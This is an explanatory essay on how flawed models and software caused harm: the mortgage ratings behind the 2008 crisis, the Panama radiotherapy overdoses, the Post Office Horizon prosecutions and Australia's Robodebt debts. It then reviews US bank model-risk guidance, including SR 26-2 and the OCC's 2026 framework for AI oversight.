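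Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used statistical models to estimate how likely each tranche was to suffer losses, and gave the safest ones their top rating, AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, reported in *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* that most subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit histories, ended up in mortgage-backed securities. Agencies rated most of these securities investment grade, meaning relatively safe.

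This slicing can genuinely make a safe security out of risky loans, but only if the loans do not all fail together. Default correlation measures how strongly one borrower's default is associated with another's. If two loans each have a probability p of default and their default correlation is ρ, then:

Probability that both default = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two loans each have a 5% chance of default and their defaults are uncorrelated, both default 0.25% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 0.73%, nearly three times as much.

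The effect is much larger in a pool. Suppose each of the 100 mortgages in a pool has a 5% chance of default in a given year, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss to that tranche is about 1 in 50 million.

Now suppose that nine years out of ten are good, with a default rate of 2%, and one is bad, with a rate of 32%. Each mortgage still has an average default probability of 5%, and the correlation between any two is only 0.17. But in nearly every bad year more than 20 mortgages default, so the chance of a loss on the top tranche is about 1 in 10.

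Pooling mortgage tranches a second time does not help if a bad year affects the whole country. Suppose a CDO combines middle tranches from 100 such pools, and each tranche becomes worthless when more than ten mortgages in its pool default. Each tranche fails about one year in ten. If they failed independently, the chance of more than 30 failing in the same year would be well under one in a million, and the CDO's top slice could look extremely safe. In this example nearly all of them fail in the same year, so the top slice is almost as risky as the tranches inside the CDO.

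### Ten good years

An agency could check a borrower's income or the size of a loan, but it could not observe default correlation directly. It had to estimate the correlation from past defaults, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the number of bad years in the data. In the example above, ten years of records have a 35% chance of containing no bad year. An analyst would then see about 2% of mortgages default every year and conclude that defaults were rare and almost unrelated. Adding records for a million more loans from the same ten years would only make the analyst more confident in that conclusion.

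The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that the models Moody's and S&P used from 2004 to 2007 had inadequate data to predict how high-risk mortgages would perform. Subprime lending had grown so recently that there was little experience of it during a fall in house prices.

Investors could not learn much from experience either. In the example, a top tranche with a 10% chance of a loss each year has a 59% chance of going five years without one. An investor who had bought several would probably have seen them all do well together and mistaken this for repeated confirmation of the rating.

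### One failure shared by everyone

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that, by some estimates, Moody's, S&P and Fitch issued about 98% of all credit ratings. Regulations restricted some financial institutions to investment-grade securities, so a rating could determine which securities they were allowed to own. An investor who spread money across 50 AAA tranches might have seemed well diversified, but still depended on the same few models and the same assumption about defaults.

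In mid-2007 Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds, then thousands, of mortgage securities and CDOs. They eventually cut the vast majority of the AAA ratings to junk, the label for risky debt. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the downgrades damaged financial firms worldwide and triggered sales of securities that had lost their investment-grade status.

The ratings caused a common-mode failure, in which many investors made the same mistake. A single fund that overvalues a security can usually sell it to others at a modest loss. When thousands of investors discover the same mistake at once, few buyers are left, and each forced sale pushes down the price of what the others hold. The ratings therefore increased both the number of investors who lost money and their average loss.

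The Subcommittee called the downgrades perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the crisis. But a downgrade mostly reveals losses that defaults have already made likely. Without ratings, borrowers would still have defaulted, though investors would probably have financed fewer mortgages.

### Incentives or mathematics

The rating agencies earned money from the banks whose securities they rated, which gave them a reason to rate them generously. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that the models behind CDOs "proved tragically wrong", but also that everyone who helped make the securities, including the agencies, earned fees based on the volume sold. The Senate investigators also blamed both poor models and other causes, namely too few resources, competition for market share and pressure from investment banks.

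Some critics consider the incentives more important than the mathematics. The Fiscal Times' *The Corruption of the Rating Agencies* argues that the agencies approved CDOs they could barely understand because the business was so profitable, and that banks designed securities to exploit weaknesses in the ratings. Such exploitation can do harm even if a model's ratings are right on average, because banks will create more of the securities it rates too high, and the average rating on the market will then be too high.

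*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) looked for evidence of "rating shopping", in which a bank asks several agencies for ratings and uses the most generous. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which is consistent with shopping, and those rated only by S&P did worse than those rated only by Moody's or Fitch. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which left less room for shopping. The study instead named reliance on models that ignored economy-wide default correlation as one of the main causes of the crisis, though it called its evidence for this anecdotal.

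These results make it unlikely that rating shopping alone caused the collapse, but they do not rule out bias at the agencies. If all three agencies had lowered their standards to keep market share, tranches with three ratings would have been overrated too, and comparing them with single-rated tranches would not have revealed the bias.

Some of the banks that created these securities kept large amounts of them and lost billions, which suggests that many people there believed the ratings. But the employees who arranged the deals had often already received their bonuses, and shareholders bore most of the losses.

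Uncertainty about default correlation made a wide range of estimates defensible, and the fees gave the rating agencies a reason to prefer low ones. An agency that assumed house prices could fall nationwide would have awarded fewer AAA ratings and lost business to its competitors, and it could not have proved it was right until prices fell.

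## Inquiries into software that injured or wrongly accused people

Cancer patients in Panama, post office managers in Britain and benefit recipients in Australia had no say in the software that others used to make decisions about them, whereas investors could refuse to buy a mortgage security they did not understand. Each case lacked a different check. Physicists in Panama never recalculated the doses, the Post Office withheld the data that accused managers needed, and the Australian government no longer looked for evidence before claiming a debt.

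### Five blocks in a program for four

The National Oncology Institute in Panama City treated tumours by aiming gamma rays at them from several directions, with shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. A planning program from the US company Multidata calculated how long each beam should stay on. Physicists traced the outlines of the blocks on a tablet to enter them into the program, which accepted at most four blocks per beam.

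One oncologist wanted a fifth block for some patients, to protect scar tissue from surgery. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, knowing that this would make the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found what looked like a better solution, which was to trace all the blocks as if they were one, following the inner edges in one loop and the outer edges in another. The program accepted the outline and drew the blocks in the right places. This method was also quicker, so the physicists began using it for patients with four blocks too.

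A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, later reproduced the error. According to its report, *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), the treatment time was essentially correct if the two loops ran in opposite directions. If both ran in the same direction, the program calculated only about half the true dose at a point 10 cm deep. Treatment time is the prescribed dose divided by the rate at which radiation reaches the tumour, so halving the rate doubled the time. The same error occurred when the team entered a single small block in one corner, which should have made almost no difference.

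The manual did not explain how to trace a block, but it said that an outline could run clockwise or anticlockwise without affecting the result. A physicist who read that had little reason to suspect that direction mattered.

### What a hand calculation would have shown

Cari Borrás, a physicist at the Pan American Health Organization who helped investigate the overdoses, reports in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006) that the physicists had entered the blocks as a single shape for 56 patients. For 28 of them, both loops happened to run in the same direction. These patients received on average 65% more radiation than prescribed, and up to 105% more. The average excess was below 100% partly because some of their beams had no blocks. By August 2005, 23 of the 28 had died, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation.

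Two physicists signed each patient's chart, but they checked only that the figures matched the prescription and the computer printout. Nobody checked the treatment time itself, which would have taken a few multiplications for each beam:

Dose = time × dose rate × field-size factor × depth factor × tray factor

The depth factor is the share of the maximum dose that remains at the tumour's depth. The other two factors adjust for the width of the beam and for the tray that holds the blocks. For one beam used on an overexposed patient, the IAEA's figures give 1.19 minutes × 1.73 grays per minute × 1.05 × 0.54 × 0.982, or about 1.15 grays. The patient's four beams added up to 3.77 grays a day. The institute's oncologists normally prescribed a daily dose of 1.8 to 2 grays, so a physicist could have found the error by hand calculation before the first treatment.

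Staff might also have noticed the long treatment times. In a sample of other patients with similar cancers, most beams stayed on for 0.5 to 0.8 minutes, about half as long. But the institute treated more than 70 people a day on its only working machine, often in the evening with just a technician present, and the oncologists saw their patients for follow-up at a different hospital.

In November 2000 oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the patients' treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong, because they again took the computer's results as correct. Outside auditors tested the program in February 2001, while the overdoses were continuing, and measured doses within 2.1% of the intended ones. They tested it only with normal inputs because nobody had told them about the new way of entering blocks. The physicists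 identified the problem in March.

One error spread to a second clinic. A patient with intestinal complications left the institute after six sessions and finished his treatment at a private clinic, so the IAEA thought he had received only 19 grays. Borrás found that a physicist who worked at both places had converted the institute's wrong treatment time for the private clinic's machine, and that the patient had received 93 grays instead of 65.

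### Who was responsible in Panama

The institute had not followed the manual's instruction to verify results independently. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, named the lack of verification as one of three contributing factors, along with how the physicists had entered the blocks and how the software interpreted them.

Borrás reports that Multidata had already received at least six complaints about calculation errors involving certain blocks and had not found the cause. The FDA found that the newest version could make the same error. A general warning to check everything is a poor substitute for rejecting input the program cannot handle, especially when the program draws that input correctly.

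A Panamanian court sentenced two physicists to four years in prison and acquitted a third. The two convicted physicists appealed. Prosecutors charged neither the hospital nor the oncologists. The physicists had made the mistake, but managers had let them change a procedure without testing it and had never required anyone to check the program's results.

Borrás also describes a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent, England, that gave 1,045 patients too little radiation between 1982 and 1990 because staff did not fully understand their planning system. Cancer returned in the treated area in 492 of them. Underdoses are much harder to spot than overdoses, which cause symptoms that a doctor may notice, because cancer often returns even after correct treatment. This may be why the error lasted eight years instead of seven months.

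### Shortfalls at the Post Office

Self-employed managers called subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which recorded each branch's transactions and worked out how much cash it should hold:

Shortfall = cash that Horizon expects − cash in the branch

If Horizon records a transaction wrongly, a branch can appear short of cash when no money is missing. In 2015, a subpostmaster serving the Scottish town of Dalmellington tried to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so the subpostmaster pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the cash four times. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu looked for other cases and found 112 at 88 branches over five years. Staff had already corrected most of them.

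Someone with access to the full records could see that the same delivery appeared four times. Subpostmasters could recount their cash but could not inspect Fujitsu's error logs. They also did not know that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely, and the Post Office denied this for years.

The Post Office generally demanded that subpostmasters make up any shortfall. Many used their savings or borrowed from relatives. Some signed accounts they knew did not balance so that they could open the next day, and then faced charges of false accounting. The signed accounts made the evidence against them look stronger, even though the original loss might never have existed.

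Reports differ on how many people were prosecuted. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, 50 to 60 of which did not lead to a conviction. That implies roughly 940 to 950 convictions, which fits the BBC's figure of more than 900 people wrongly accused. Other outlets say that about 1,000 people were convicted, apparently confusing prosecutions with convictions. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated and prosecuted the suspects.

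### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone using a computer record as evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule because it had become hard to satisfy for complex systems. Parliament voted in 1999 to repeal it. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

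Without the presumption, prosecutors might have to call a software engineer whenever they relied on a phone bill or a shop's till receipts. A defendant can still challenge the record but needs some evidence of a fault, and in the Horizon cases Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence.

Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon might have caused her £74,000 shortfall. Her expert asked for far more data than he received. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a bug that affected about 60 branches. They noted a concern that the bug could affect court cases if it became widely known. Nobody told Misra's lawyers. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

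Even a very reliable system can be wrong in a large share of disputed cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Horizon gives correct monthly accounts for 99.9% of 12,000 branches and shows a false shortfall at the other 12. If thefts cause six more shortfalls a month, two-thirds of the 18 shortfalls are false. A court that hears only that the system is 99.9% reliable might conclude that the defendant is almost certainly guilty, when the defendant is probably innocent.

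In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and expecting the accused to prove otherwise. The legal presumption made this easier but did not entitle the Post Office to withhold evidence of bugs.

### The High Court judgment

About 550 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the main older contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their assistants or by their own carelessness or error, but not for every shortfall that Horizon showed.

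Fraser's second judgment, in December 2019, dealt with the software. Experts for both sides agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 separate bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser concluded that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its replacement was better but still had significant bugs. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat.

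Just before the second judgment, the Post Office had settled the case for £57.75 million, but most of the money went to legal and funding costs. About £12 million remained for the claimants, roughly £20,000 each, much less than many had lost.

### The inquiry and the cases still open

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original Horizon could make errors. It said the Post Office had, for practical purposes, "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reports that employees also knew of faults in the later version.

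This volume was mainly about the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reported that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and that the inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of the scandal. By October 2025, compensation schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. That averages about £130,000 each. Many of the recipients had paid to cover false shortfalls but had not been prosecuted.

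In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing subpostmasters' convictions by law, because appeals would have taken years. The act covered prosecutions by the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service, but not those by the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefits and had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with help from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) described complaints that the department's review of these cases was too slow.

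The 2024 act did not change the presumption about computers either. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software records. Restoring the old rule alone might achieve little, because an organisation that believes its system works can easily certify that it does. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had earlier proposed a more useful rule, requiring anyone who relies on a computer record to first disclose known bugs, audits and records of changes to the system. This would have helped Misra without requiring a software expert in every trial.

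The rest of the inquiry's report could not appear before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, and the police were waiting for it before recommending any charges. By the end of November 2026 they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

### An annual income divided by 26

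Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported to the government with the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office. The scheme wrongly treated an annual average as evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, although the software's arithmetic was correct.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports no income. Dividing her annual income by 26 makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work.

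Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by A$450. The system therefore calculates that the government has overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. It is least reliable for people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year. A low error rate among all taxpayers would therefore be weak evidence that averaging was accurate for the people the scheme targeted.

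### Removing the reviewer

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of records was a reason to investigate. A compliance officer could contact the person and ask employers for payslips, then work out what the person had earned each fortnight. Staff sometimes used averages, but much less often than under Robodebt. Investigations were expensive, so the government pursued only some of the mismatches.

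In 2016 the government moved the process online. The system sent a letter asking the recipient to confirm or correct their annual income. If the person did not reply, or could not supply fortnightly details, the system averaged the income and calculated a debt, often adding a 10% penalty. In most cases no staff member examined the evidence first. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

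This moved the burden of proof to recipients. The law required the government to prove a debt, but recipients now had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five or six years earlier. Some had moved house and never saw the letter. Others could not reach a former employer that had closed. The government could legally demand payroll records but seldom did.

The change saved the government money partly by shifting the work of checking from officers to recipients, who were worse at it. If an officer needed A$100 of staff time to obtain old payslips and a recipient needed two days of unpaid effort, automation could look efficient in the department's budget while increasing the total work.

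### The Royal Commission and the settlements

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that an averaged income could not, by itself, establish that Deanna Amato owed a debt. It stopped relying solely on averages, and in 2020 it began refunding the money. When the court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation.

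A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from people who were anxious, ashamed or unable to pay for necessities because of the debts, and from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves. It found that the scheme had cost the government about A$565 million more than it had saved.

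The Commission found several points at which officials could have stopped the scheme. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal to Cabinet omitted any mention of the averaging or the need to change the legislation. From 2017 tribunal members ruled against averaged debts, but the government did not appeal, so their decisions set no precedent and the scheme continued. Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints. In 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised.

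In September 2025 the government agreed, subject to court approval, to pay a further A$475 million to settle an appeal that relied on evidence from the Royal Commission. With the 2021 settlement, this would bring compensation to A$587 million, on top of the refunds.

### Three faults and three missing checks

| Case | Main fault | Who could have checked | Why complaints had little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
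| Panama | The software mishandled an unintended input | The physicists, by hand | Reviewers assumed that the computed time was right |
| Horizon | Some records were wrong, and the Post Office treated shortfalls as losses | Fujitsu and the Post Office, from their records | The Post Office suspected the people complaining |
| Robodebt | Officials inferred fortnightly income from an annual average | The government, by asking employers | Officials dealt with debts one by one and kept the method |

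More software testing would have helped in Panama and at the Post Office, but Robodebt could have passed every test of its arithmetic. It needed a check on whether an average was acceptable evidence. This was a legal question as well as a statistical one, and government lawyers answered it before the scheme started.

Complaints could have provided an easy check on the software in all three cases, because the people affected knew things that it did not record. A subpostmaster knew that she had not taken any money, and a benefit recipient knew when he had been out of work. Someone who had stolen money or hidden income might say the same, so officials could easily dismiss any single complaint. They had much less excuse for ignoring hundreds of similar complaints, which only they could compare.

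The incentives also differed. Nobody at the Panamanian institute gained from an overdose, and the physicists found the error about four months after the first unusual symptoms. The Post Office recovered money from false shortfalls, and the Australian government counted debts as savings. Both had a reason to accept the computer's answer, like the JPMorgan staff who questioned only the unwelcome risk figures. Three cases are too few to show that incentives caused the longer delays in Britain and Australia, especially since radiation injuries are easier to recognise than accounting errors.

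### Trust or misconduct?

Trust in the software explains the radiation overdoses in Panama well, since there is no sign that the physicists knew its answer was wrong. Trust explains only part of what happened at the Post Office. Judges, juries and many defence lawyers had little reason to doubt Horizon, and some Post Office investigators may have believed that subpostmasters were stealing.

Notes from before Misra's trial show that other people at the Post Office knew better by 2010 at the latest. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for it had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting after that, but people it had already convicted did not receive the advice until 2020. Trust in a computer alone cannot explain this silence. The inquiry's phrase "knew or should have known" does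 not settle how many individuals deliberately hid the truth, and no criminal court has decided that.

The judge who approved the 2021 Robodebt settlement thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later obtained internal documents and questioned officials in public, and reached a much harsher view. It found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding and said he had relied on his department's advice. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission initially declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but agreed to do so in 2025.

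Robodebt is weak evidence that people trust computers too much, because senior officials had warnings that the method was unlawful and some of them kept it going. Automation mattered mainly because it let them apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people without needing hundreds of staff to agree. Compliance officers had objected to income averaging from the start, but once the system calculated the debts, they could no longer stop a letter by refusing.

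## Official guidance on model risk

US bank regulators want reviewers to have the power to stop a method they have doubts about. They call this effective challenge, and it has been central to their guidance on models since 2011. The government lawyers who warned that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful did not have this power, and neither did the reviewers who found problems in JPMorgan's new risk model.

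The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the first version of the US guidance, known as SR 11-7, on 4 April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a less detailed text, SR 26-2. The British government wrote separate guidance for its own models after a faulty calculation led it to cancel a rail franchise competition in 2012.

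### Which models need the most attention

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, did not require a model to be complex and also covered methods based on mathematical theories. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell comparing the two texts, notes that the old definition could cover a very wide range of tools.

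Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. An accurate model can still have high model risk if people use it for the wrong purpose.

Banks are supposed to judge each model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, and is higher if the model is complex, uses poor data or depends on many assumptions. Materiality depends on how much business the output affects (exposure) and what the bank uses it for (purpose). Materiality is close to what Thorne and Collins call criticality. A material model needs thorough checks, but for an immaterial one it may be enough to keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it material.

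Banks should also consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models share data, methods or assumptions and could go wrong together. The mortgage ratings of 2007 are an extreme example, although the shared assumption there affected a whole market.

### A car-loan model, step by step

Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets builds a model to decide who can have a $10,000 car loan. (All the numbers are invented.) The model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default. The bank makes $400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on a default, so it breaks even at the probability p where:

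400 × (1 − p) = 6,000 × p

This gives p = 6.25%. To leave a small margin, the bank approves applicants whose estimated probability is below 6%.

The model has few inputs, but it makes the large assumption that future borrowers will behave like past ones. Its exposure is high, because the bank plans to make 200,000 of these loans a year, worth $2 billion in total. The bank also uses the estimates to calculate how much capital it must hold, and the agencies consider a model riskier if it serves regulatory requirements. The model is therefore material, and the bank should validate it thoroughly, normally before using it.

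Validation has three parts. The first is evaluating the model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and data. Here the validators learn that the developers used loans from 2022 to 2024, when unemployment was low, and that the data includes only people whom loan officers had approved. The model therefore has no information about recessions or about the kind of applicant the officers turned away. Checking the code would not reveal this, because the calculations may all be correct.

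Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what actually happened. The validators take 10,000 loans from 2025, which the developers had not used:

| Estimated risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (average 1%) | 7,000 | 70 | 72 |
| Higher (average 4%) | 3,000 | 120 | 210 |

If defaults were independent, the total would usually be within about 27 of the predicted 190, but the actual total is 92 above that prediction. Defaults are not independent, so a bad year might explain some of the gap. But a bad year would probably have affected the low-risk group too, and the model predicted that group's defaults almost perfectly.

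The loans as a whole still make money, so the lending department might not notice a problem. But 7% of the riskier borrowers default, which is above the break-even rate. If the bank makes 60,000 of these loans a year, it expects to earn $8.6 million on them but will lose $2.9 million.

The head of lending may point to the overall profit and ask to wait for another year of data. SR 26-2 allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, as long as the bank tells the people affected about the limitations and considers controls such as a cap on the model's use. For example, the bank could limit the number of riskier loans until the developers correct the estimates.

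The third part is ongoing monitoring, which checks whether a model still works as conditions change. Defaults can take many months to appear, so the bank also tracks missed first payments and the mix of applicants. If the bank starts taking applications through an online car dealer, it may attract younger people with short payment histories. The formula would be the same, but the validators' evidence would no longer apply to many of the applicants.

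Even a bank that does all this well can overlook aggregate risk. Its mortgage and credit-card models may rely on the same unemployment forecast as the car-loan model. Each model could pass validation separately, yet all three could underestimate defaults in the same recession. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, but it makes shared assumptions easier to find only if someone records them there.

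### Effective challenge

Under SR 26-2, reviewers need enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence in the organisation to get it changed. A reviewer can have two of these and still be ineffective. The Robodebt lawyers, for example, had the expertise but too little influence. An outside consultant who reports to a bank's board has independence and influence, but might not know enough about car loans to ask which years the data came from.

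According to Sullivan & Cromwell, SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year and for boards or their delegates to approve model policies annually. It also suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. SR 26-2 drops these details and sets no timetable. It states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

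A good argument for this change is that a separate validation department can still approve every model it receives, and annual reviews of simple, stable models take time away from reviewing risky new ones. The OCC had already told small community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

But an outsider can check a date or an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a review. A bank in a hurry to use a model can persuade itself that a quick review was rigorous, especially if it likes the result. Fixed rules are wasteful for careful banks but give some protection against careless ones, and regulators do not always know in advance which banks are careful.

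### What the 2026 text leaves out

SR 26-2 excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The exclusion depends on the kind of calculation, so a spreadsheet that estimates default rates can still be a model. JPMorgan's faulty formula would be covered because it was part of a statistical estimate of risk. Magellan's missing minus sign would not be covered, nor would an accounting system such as Horizon if a bank used one.

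The agencies say they wanted to clarify the principles and adapt them to each bank's risks, after 15 years of experience and comments from the industry. Sullivan & Cromwell infer that the narrower definition is meant to cover fewer systems and to help banks that had been unsure which tools counted as models. Excluding simple arithmetic makes some sense, because the three parts of validation are a poor fit for a spreadsheet that adds up payments. Comparing the spreadsheet's inputs with the source records and testing its formulas would be more useful.

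The weakness of this definition is that it excludes simple calculations, even highly material ones, before anyone considers their exposure. A single total that determines a $1 billion payment would be excluded, although its exposure is enormous by the agencies' own standard. Most of the errors in the field audits and the EuSpRIG archive were in ordinary spreadsheets that would probably be excluded too.

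The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other forms of AI, so it would apply to a machine-learning version of the car-loan model but not to a chatbot that summarised the applicant's file for a loan officer, even if the officer nearly always followed its summary.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article, defends this exclusion, arguing that validating such tools before use is nearly impossible because vendors keep updating them and staff use them for tasks their developers never expected. The car-loan model is different, since it stays the same until the bank changes it and makes predictions that turn out right or wrong. But "nearly impossible" is too strong for a narrow task. A bank could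 test a chatbot's summaries on several hundred files that experts had already read, and repeat the test after each update. The results would apply only to that task, which is also true of test results for a credit model.

The guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may matter for smaller banks that depend heavily on models. A bank will not face "supervisory criticism" solely for ignoring it.

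### A gap, or a challenge to banks?

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, argues that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for chatbots and that the agencies were right to remove it, but that the risk comes from not replacing it. Its main concern is agents that pass work to each other. SR 11-7 assumed that each model had an owner and an independent validator, but when one agent's output becomes the next one's input, an error can spread through the whole process without anyone being clearly responsible for it.

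Some politicians want stricter oversight too. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that a group of attorneys general had asked Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

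The usual reply is that banks still have a general duty to manage their risks. SR 26-2 tells them to use their wider risk management to choose suitable controls for anything it does not cover. A footnote adds that regulators may still act against violations of the law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Harker (2026) likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use.

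Examiners do seem to be using them. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who said regulators were stepping up their efforts.

The opinion article that criticises the gap also argues, less convincingly, that examiners will treat SR 26-2 as an expectation whatever its label. It cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. But the office made that finding under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which can reject them. Guidance can count as a rule under that act without being enforceable.

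The reply about general duties is legally correct, but in practice a general duty is harder to use before anything has gone wrong. If the car-loan bank skips outcomes analysis, SR 26-2 does not allow an examiner to criticise it just for departing from the guidance. The examiner would have to argue that skipping the analysis is itself unsafe, which is much easier once the riskier loans have lost money.

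### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order published in October, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, since the OCC still considers SR 26-2 suitable for the rest.

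Its sixteen components cover matters such as permitted use, testing, vendors, cybersecurity and recovery from failures. The most important principle is that controls could be stronger where a failure would do more harm, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Sorting systems by the harm a failure would do is better than using the definition in SR 26-2, which can exclude a simple calculation no matter how much depends on it.

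Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice depends partly on the volume of work and on whether the bank can reverse a mistake. If a system approves 5,000 payments an hour, for example, one person could not read them all but might notice an unusual pattern and stop the system.

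The framework creates no requirements for banks. Examiners may use it to decide what to ask, and the OCC expects to update it regularly. It was written with the help of AI, and the OCC says a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had acted earlier. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when inspecting AI.

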